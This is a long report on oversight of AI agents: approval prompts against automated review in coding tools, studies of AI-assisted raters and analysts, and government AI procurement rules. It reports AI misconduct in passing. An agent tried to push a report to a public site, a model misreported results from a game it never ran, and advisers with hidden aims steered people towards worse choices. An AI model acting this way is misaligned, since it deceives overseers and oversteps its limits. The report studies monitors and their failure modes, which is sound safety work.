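Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the accounts involved had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

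This comparison is hard to interpret because it covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, 63 of them harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

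Users also chose their own mode, and anyone who followed the company's advice would have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where a mistake is most likely to be rated high-severity. Some manual sessions may have contained commands that no person saw, because many users had broad allow-rules. The comparison is evidence that auto mode did not cause an obvious increase in serious accidents, but it does not show that auto mode more than halves the risk.

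### The change of default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it. The mode remained optional for large organisations on the Enterprise plan and for customers who used the model through cloud services. On 22 October the company said that the following week it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

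Under the new default, software made the decisions that users who read every prompt had made themselves. Users with broad allow-rules gained a check, because auto mode sets aside rules that would let almost any command run. Users can still switch the old prompts back on.

Other companies have made similar changes. In April 2026 OpenAI added an option to its coding agent, Codex, that replaces the user's approval with review by a separate agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe it as a safer default for actions that cross the boundary of the agent's closed environment. The coding tool Cursor made automated review the default for new users. Its developers Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted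 at least once in about 7% of conversations. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the feature as a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and to approve actions themselves if they need strict control.

### Designing agents around the overseer

The experiment supports a complaint that Mitchell and colleagues published in the same month, that current agents are designed in ways that undermine human oversight. But they draw a different conclusion, that developers should redesign agents around what an overseer needs. Automating approval is not enough to meet those needs, because somebody still has to understand what the agent is doing when the automated check fails.

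They argue that an agent gives its user several jobs at once. Programmers have their own work to finish, and must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe, and what it might lead to. This means keeping track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it is using, while it produces material faster than anyone can read. People under such a load fall back on quick judgments, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The more they do this, the less they know about the code, and the harder it becomes to notice a mistake.

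Mitchell and colleagues also describe how bad oversight could make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later review harder. Mitchell and colleagues propose this mechanism but do not show that it has happened. Still, a 97% approval rate from users who miss most dangerous commands in a test would be a poor signal to train on.

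Proposed changes involve both the software and the workplace. Developers could let routine actions run without a prompt, group related changes so that a person can review them together, and ask the reviewer questions at important moments, for example about what assumption an approval depends on. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. They could also plant known errors to find out whether reviewers notice them.

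Anthropic's experiment was a planted-error test of this kind, and a company could run a smaller one on its own staff. Planting ten harmless fakes over several weeks would give a rough estimate of a person's catch rate. Someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would have less than a 1% chance of refusing five or more of the ten. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results to judge performance.

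They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. In the experiment, the testers who had seen the most prompts caught the fewest dangerous commands, which gives this answer some support. But the experiment covered only single sessions, and adaptation might take months.

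Their case for the remedies is weaker. Nobody has shown that these changes would meaningfully increase the share of coding agents' errors that people catch, and the evidence from medicine is mixed. Asking doctors for their own answer first did not help them classify heart sounds, though warnings about particular recommendations did help doctors with diagnoses. Users may also resist the changes. Many programmers already write rules to bypass approval prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

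Once an automated check is running, a human reviewer adds safety only by catching what the check misses. The testers in the table caught 5% of the check's 116 misses. To halve the misses, a redesign would have to raise that to 50%, or 58. Overseers who know the project and have time to think might catch that many, but this would need testing.

### Reviewing plans instead of commands

The automated check and the proposed redesign are compatible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that do not need human judgment, and the usage data suggest that people might apply their judgment to plans, which users reject 13 times as often as they refuse commands. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users can compare it with what they want, and they have better information about that than any classifier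 has. Commands, by contrast, arrive in the middle of something else, are written in technical notation, and often make sense only in light of earlier steps.

The 39% shows that users are willing to disagree with a plan, so they presumably read it. But the gap does not prove that people catch dangerous plans. Many rejections probably mean that the user preferred another approach, and Anthropic has not published a test with planted errors in plans.

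Reviewing the plan would also bring people in early, when many errors begin. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of AI agents back to their first error. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so an agent returned to an earlier state would have repeated the mistake. Most of the agents were answering research questions rather than writing software, so the proportions may differ for coding agents.

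Some dangerous actions never appear in a plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Even a careful review of the plan would have missed the problem, because the agent chose the public site only after the upload failed. Every command therefore still needs a check, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that software checks commands better than people who answer prompts all day.

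It may be worth asking a person to approve a few actions as they come up, because the agent cannot undo them or because they affect other people. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations that does this. In its default mode, the agent can freely edit files in the user's project, but it must ask before it writes elsewhere or submits a job. It must ask before submitting a job even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

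Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers, though. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed eight of the assistant's 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The 44 participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who had to approve everything, even though most of the prompts they saw were about such actions. The prompts described each action without advising for or against it, so a warning with a reason might have helped. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether the user can reverse the action.

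People can also decide some questions before the agent starts. Yan had a third group set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about under those rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, yet felt as much in control as the other groups. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action without blocking any required ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Auto mode now includes a few such rules by default. For example, it is meant never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

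## Reviewers and analysts who are themselves helped by AI

AI systems produce more text, code and analysis than people can check unaided, so reviewers increasingly use AI to help. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that this help can make people less useful as an independent check. In one, people with an AI assistant corrected fewer of a model's mistakes than people who worked alone. In the other, a coin toss decided which option an AI agent favoured, and the professional analysts using the agent usually chose that option.

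### How often people are right when the model is wrong

Human-AI complementarity, also called synergy, is possible only if the person and the AI system make different mistakes. To find out how different the mistakes are, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which answers to a question about a culture were true. Three people rated each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

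The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the people are right and the model is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the people are wrong and the model is right. An ideal selector would always pick a correct answer when either side had one, so its accuracy is

P(model right) + Ω.

People working without assistance were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. All the items fall into four groups:

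| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The ideal selector would therefore reach an accuracy of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In the earlier notation for catch rates and false overrides, Ω is ec and R is (1−e)f. Replacing all the model's answers with the human answers would remove errors on 12.7% of items and add them on 15.5%, raising the error rate from 34.7% to 37.5%. People can therefore improve on the model here only if someone knows when to prefer their answers.

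The accuracy figures do not describe everyday performance, because the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. The 78.0% also overstates what people know. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of the model's errors. If the model was wrong 34.7% of the time, the coin's opportunity would be about 17%, which is larger than the people's even though nobody could make use of it.

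Disagreements are better evidence of human skill when people are right in most of them. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Part of the difference was general caution, since people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. But people were not more suspicious than Sonnet in every setting. In reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly flagged as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake on only two.

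A second AI model would have been a less useful partner than the human raters. On the 3,163 test items, an ideal selector choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% for people and Gemini or 79.1% for people and Sonnet. Each model was slightly more accurate than the people, but the two models tended to fail on the same items.

### What the assistance changed

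Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, called Top-N, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose one. They randomised the order of the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not just pick the model's top answer.

In the second, called iterative subtask delegation, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. If its answers to a smaller question mostly agreed, the software filled in that answer as a suggestion the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining questions, and Gemini either divided the unresolved ones further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. This was meant to save human effort for the parts Gemini answered inconsistently.

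Overall accuracy barely moved under either method, but the kinds of mistake people made changed a great deal. The last column of this table follows from the published figures:

| Assistance | Compared with | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
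| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

If the raters' answers replaced the model's, the fourth column would be their catch rate. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. People without help would correct about 127 of those, and people who saw Sonnet's candidates would correct about 71. The second group would also change about 48 fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. Overall accuracy alone therefore hides most of the effect of the assistance.

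Whether the trade is a bad one depends on the reviewer's job. For an organisation that just wants a good answer, the subtask method helped slightly. People who used it scored 66.5% on the test items, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone, though Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. If the reviewer is there to catch what the model misses, both methods made the review worse. On unsafe detailed plans for a household robot, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. With candidate answers, they therefore approved nearly twice as many unsafe plans.

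Showing raters alternative answers did not protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about deception, and 16% in a set about which of two replies a user had preferred. They could not see the ranking, so the reasons Sonnet gave may have made its top answer more convincing. The subtask method also left people less to do than its designers intended. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer.

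In one example, a user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether they resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user had preferred that reply, and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's rationale described the movie question as out of place, and Gemini's output described it as a hallucinated or irrelevant reference. All six assisted raters chose the other reply. The researchers had not shown the models or the raters the earlier conversation, so the models' objection was reasonable. The example shows how an assistant can replace three raters' separate judgments with its own, although which reply should count as correct here is debatable.

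### Why the comparison is not causal

Shi and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute these differences to the assistance. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgments about household robots, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted groups, so a few unusually careful raters could account for some of the difference on unsafe plans.

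The comparison also uses each model's answer from a separate run, which was not always the advice that raters saw. This matters most for factual questions, because the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters. Raters' accuracy on those questions fell by 26.3 percentage points with the candidate answers, probably in part because the assistant could not search the web.

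Such comparisons can easily go wrong, and the researchers had to correct two errors in early versions of the data before publishing. On the factual questions, they had included older ratings, which gave the unassisted group about seven raters per item instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of formatting, which made the subtask method look better than it was.

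Even so, the share of errors that people corrected fell by similar amounts after two different methods were used with two different models. Overreliance is a plausible cause, and it would also explain why people did better when the model was right. A randomised experiment is still needed to establish how large the effect is.

### Choosing between the human and the model

An organisation could keep the unassisted human answers and use software called a router to choose between the human's answer and the model's for each item. The researchers tried routers that chose whichever answer had higher confidence, that used the human's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, or that predicted each side's chance of being right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination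 after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

The best router between Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0% on the test items, one point above Sonnet alone. An ideal selector would have reached 79.1%.

The routers failed mainly because confidence poorly predicted who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 and Gemini's with 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Agreement among the three human raters scored 0.64. Recalibrating the models' confidence did not reliably improve these scores.

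This kind of router fails when the model is confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times for 39 items that people had judged correctly. The router resolved ties in the model's favour, so it discarded all 39 human corrections. One router trained on Gemini's results chose the model every time, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

Another approach used a language model to read each question and guess whether people or AI would do better. It recovered more human corrections but also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones. On the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, which were the closest to safety monitoring, the confidence-based router and both versions of this approach all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, the share they all missed was only 3–4%.

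### Analysts whose agent had taken a side

Unlike the raters, who judged answers that someone else had produced, professionals who work with an agent help produce the answer themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that these professionals still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that measures the effects of interventions.

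Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, using the model Claude Opus 4.8, to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The analyst had to estimate the service's productivity gain from the cooperative's data. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

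The task included four choices of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference in change over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

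Either option was defensible in each case, but the choice could affect the result. Suppose the service raised output by 5% on large farms and 1% on small ones, and the large farms were a fifth of the farms but grew four-fifths of the crop. Weighting by production would give an average gain of 4.2%, which meets the board's target, while counting every farm equally would give 1.8%, which falls short.

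For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to abandon the option if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

Across four methodological decisions, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This made them 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. A coin flip had set the agent's preference, so this difference cannot come from the agent and the analyst independently recognising the better method.

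Many analysts probably had not formed an opinion before the agent gave its own. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, reports that the agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家 adds that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a study of 50 people could be too small to detect a moderate difference.

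### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They may have felt more responsible for the recommendation, or followed their own estimate once they had one.

However, the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted the recommendation using only the four coin tosses about method and were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis needs repeating with more people, but the mechanism is plausible. A manager who checks only whether the recommendation follows from the estimate would not notice that the agent had helped determine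 the estimate.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun, which weakens the protection registration gives against choosing a favourable analysis after seeing results. Late registration is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 86% and 50%. It would matter more for a borderline result such as the effect on the recommendation, but the researchers reported that effect as nonsignificant.

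A bigger limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides, which may make it more persistent than an ordinary one. They also used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. But an agent without hidden instructions may still favor some options. When the researchers ran one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

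### Why this measures deference and not error

The 86% measures deference, or how far the agent's preference determined decisions that analysts were supposed to make. It is not a catch rate, because the experiment deliberately measured decisions in which both options were defensible, so there were no errors to catch. Appropriate reliance is also undefined when neither answer is wrong.

People can defer more to an AI agent and still make fewer errors. IT之家 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell, from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 people in the trial had the agent, so the coin tosses do not make this a randomised comparison, and other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap that large suggests that the agent was useful on this task, and an employer could reasonably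 accept some deference in exchange for fewer serious errors.

The benefit may not carry over to other work. Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals taking a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the work and examined the agent's output, but completed less. The study was small and participants chose how much to delegate, so it cannot show that delegation caused the invalid work.

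Researchers can measure deference to an AI adviser as error when the adviser favours a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Each decision had one option designed to be best, and some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. About 79–87% of participants still called them helpful in the financial decisions.

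The analysts' own accounts also would not have shown a reader which choices the agent had influenced. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may still have been aware of its influence, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it, whoever first suggested them.

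That is a problem when an organisation treats a signature as evidence of independent judgment. Teams that use the same agent, like doctors who consult the same system, may agree mostly because of that agent's preference. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will miss this, because each analysis may be sound.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the person's view before giving their own, or present the best case for each option. Asking first would at least show whether the person has a view. The 60% switching rate suggests that asking first would reduce deference but not end it, though people who already held a view may have differed from the rest in other ways. Asking doctors for their own answer first did not help them classify heart sounds.

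Showing people several options has also had mixed results. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers seldom picked the right one when the model preferred another. In that test, however, one model wrote all the reasons and may have argued better for the answer it preferred. A fairer test would have a separate model argue for each answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method based on this idea in 2018, called AI safety via debate, in which two models defend different answers and a person picks the winner. It relies on a true claim being easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws.

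In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could upset this. In a preregistered study, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a tactic aimed at a known weakness in human judgment. That side relied on early information, included logical fallacies, used jargon or made its case longer. Either the truthful or the mistaken side could use the tactic, so the researchers could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

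The tactics moved judgments towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a debate that would otherwise split the judges evenly, that side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which tactic is most dangerous. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way, so the result shows that people are vulnerable to such tactics, but not how often a model would learn to use them.

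People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the tactics, but the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The two stories in which the truthful side went first may have been easier. The study also had no group that heard only one side, so it does not show whether a debate is better or worse than the one-sided advice the analysts received.

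For questions of method like the analysts', a person may not need to choose a single answer. Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis, which an agent could run quickly. If 15 of them met the board's target, the agent's choice of methods would hardly matter. If eight did, the analyst would know that the recommendation depended on a judgment and could tell the board so. Someone would still have to check that the agent had not omitted a reasonable alternative.

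When a question has a right answer, directing people to evidence may help more than directing them to arguments. In the debate study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence identified the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. They may simply have been better at solving the case, so Liu and colleagues propose testing checklists that ask judges to assess the evidence and logic before they decide. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results it had found but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing such methods on answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because a router based on confidence may never send those answers to a person.

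## Human review when governments buy AI

An overseer can use only the information and controls that a system provides. Before signing a contract, a government agency can bargain for logs, explanations, access for testing, adjustable thresholds and a right to stop using the system. It has less leverage afterwards, because the vendor already has the sale and switching to a competitor may mean converting data and retraining staff.

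### Which American uses count as high-impact

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) governs how federal agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) governs how they buy it. Neither covers national security systems.

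The memo on use reserves its strictest requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, benefits, job or safety. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, assessing defendants for bail, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a particular tool is an exception must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a tool an exception.

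The memo on buying adopts the same definition but paraphrases it as output that is "the primary basis" for a decision. A fraud score given the same weight as an investigator's interview could be a principal basis without being the primary one, so a purchasing officer who read only the memo on buying might treat the score as low-risk.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, interpreted the test narrowly in August 2026. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. The hiring agency then doesn't have to test the tool before use, assess its impact or monitor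 it for harm.

OPM's reasoning depends on officials actually doing an independent review, and an agency would find out whether they do through testing and monitoring. It could have some officials rate applicants without the AI's recommendation and compare their ratings with those of officials who saw it. When Green and Chen made this kind of comparison for bail predictions, seeing the model's estimate moved people about 61% of the way towards it. If a hiring tool had that much influence, it would be hard to argue that its output was not a principal basis for the decision.

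### What high-impact use requires

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for each high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Agencies must safely stop any use that does not comply.

If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can submit test cases to the system and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The first method is safer because the vendor has an interest in the outcome.

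The impact assessment must state what benefit the agency expects compared with its existing process, whether the data suit the purpose, and how the system could affect privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments before signing, but the memo does not give the reviewer a veto.

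The memo requires human oversight that is "suitable" for the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. It does not require a human in the loop for every system, and gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It does require training specific to the system, which is more useful than a general course on AI if the training covers the system's known mistakes.

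People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An appeal can bring in evidence that neither the system nor the first reviewer had, such as a payslip missing from the file. Appeals help only people who know about the decision and can manage the process, so a system with few appeals may still make many mistakes.

The seven practices have two exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

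### What the contract has to secure

OMB's purchasing rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew them. They don't cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

An agency must test the AI systems on offer as far as practicable before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system, for example every three or six months. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and be hidden from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune the system to the test. The vendor must allow enough access and time for the evaluation. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify, where practicable.

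OMB recommends other useful terms but doesn't require them. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It also advises them to consider requiring notice of new AI features and to decide in advance what would make them stop using the system. Its list of contract terms doesn't include a threshold the agency can adjust, so an agency that wants one has to negotiate for it.

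The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies to use, has written a standard clause for language models. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to give the government a means of human oversight, intervention and traceability. A system that reasoned or searched in several steps would have had to summarise those steps and link to its sources, with relevant excerpts. The links would let an official check an answer against its sources. The summary is less dependable because a model can misreport what it did, as an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 did when it reported results from a game it had never run.

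The draft also held a contractor to these duties when another company owned or ran the AI system, even though the contractor might not be able to find out how that system worked. By June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA had added an exception for trade secrets to the documentation duties. It had also agreed to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause.

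The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It lets the government run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor satisfactorily addressed performance issues, so the government's right to stop using the model became stronger during the negotiations. The vendor must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. These reports are useful for working out what went wrong, but staff could rely on a worse model for a week before anyone told them.

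The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It applies only when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It does not cover a statistical fraud score, even though a wrong score could leave a family without income. An agency buying one has to write its own terms from OMB's list.

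### Canada's levels and Europe's model clauses

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses four impact levels. A federal department answers a published questionnaire about the system, the decision and the data, and the score determines the level. The decision's effects are minor and easy to reverse at level I, moderate and probably short-lived at level II, serious and hard to reverse at level III, and very serious and irreversible at level IV.

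Level I systems need no peer review. At levels II and III, the department must get at least one outside review, for instance from a university expert or a specialist in another government body. Level IV systems need more review. Systems at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at defined points, and a person must make the final decision.

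Peer review can find faults that no single case reveals, and the official who makes the final decision can notice an error in a particular file. But Canada's rule specifies who decides without ensuring that they decide well, which is why Green considers such a requirement weak as a main safeguard.

The European Union's model contract clauses for buying AI are voluntary templates, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version's clause on human oversight closely follows the AI Act and makes the provider's legal duty a contractual promise to the buyer. A city that signs such a contract in 2026 can enforce that promise immediately, while the Act's own duty for sensitive uses does not apply until December 2027. Like the Act, the clause is vague about what makes oversight effective, but a buyer can fix that by attaching a test and a pass mark to the contract.

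### A city buys a fraud score

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households and is considering a score that predicts which are claiming fraudulently. Its investigators can examine 3,000 households a year. OMB's rules do not bind cities, but the city can borrow from them.

The benefits manager writes down the problem before looking at products. The score should help investigators choose whom to examine, and nobody should lose a payment because of the score alone. City lawyers check that the city may use the data this way, and claimants' groups comment on the plan. If most overpayments come from the city's own slow processing, the city should stop the purchase here, because a fraud score would not prevent them.

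For the trial, past investigations would make a poor test, because the city picked those households on suspicion. Analysts instead choose 1,000 households at random, and investigators examine them without seeing any scores. This takes four months of the investigators' time. The analysts then run the vendor's software on the city's own computers, so that the vendor sees neither the cases nor the findings. The results might be:

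| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 884 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The score was right for 90.8% of households, as the vendor could truthfully advertise, but a score that never flagged anyone would have been right for 96%. The fraud rate among flagged households is more informative. Investigators would find fraud in 24% of them, compared with 4% of households chosen at random, so the score helps investigators decide where to look. It flagged 24 of the 40 frauds, or 60%, but with so few frauds in the sample, the true figure could easily be 45% or 74%.

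The analysts also have to compare groups. Perhaps 288 of the 960 innocent households have irregular earnings, and the score flagged 36 of them (12.5%) but only 40 of the other 672 (6.0%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The city then has to test its investigators. Analysts remove the findings from the 100 flagged files and give the files to investigators who have not seen them, showing the score on a random half. Suppose the investigators clear 80% of the innocent households and wrongly clear 10% of the fraudulent ones. They would accuse about 37 households, and about 15 of those accusations (41%) would be false. To get the false share below 5%, they would have to clear at least 75 of the 76 innocent households. Few of the reviewers described so far came close to that. The city could reduce the harm more reliably by asking a flagged household for documents and continuing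 to pay it until someone has checked the documents.

If investigators who see the score clear fewer innocent households than those who don't, the score is biasing the review. The city could then use the score only to choose which files to review, and hide it from whoever decides the case.

The following table shows who would review each stage and which findings should stop the purchase:

| Stage | Who reviews it | Findings that should stop the purchase |
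|---|---|---|
| Needs statement | Benefits manager, lawyers, claimants' groups | The score would not address the main cause of overpayments, or the law forbids using the data |
| Trial of the score | City analysts | It does no better than the current way of choosing cases, or it wrongly flags one group far more often and nobody can correct this |
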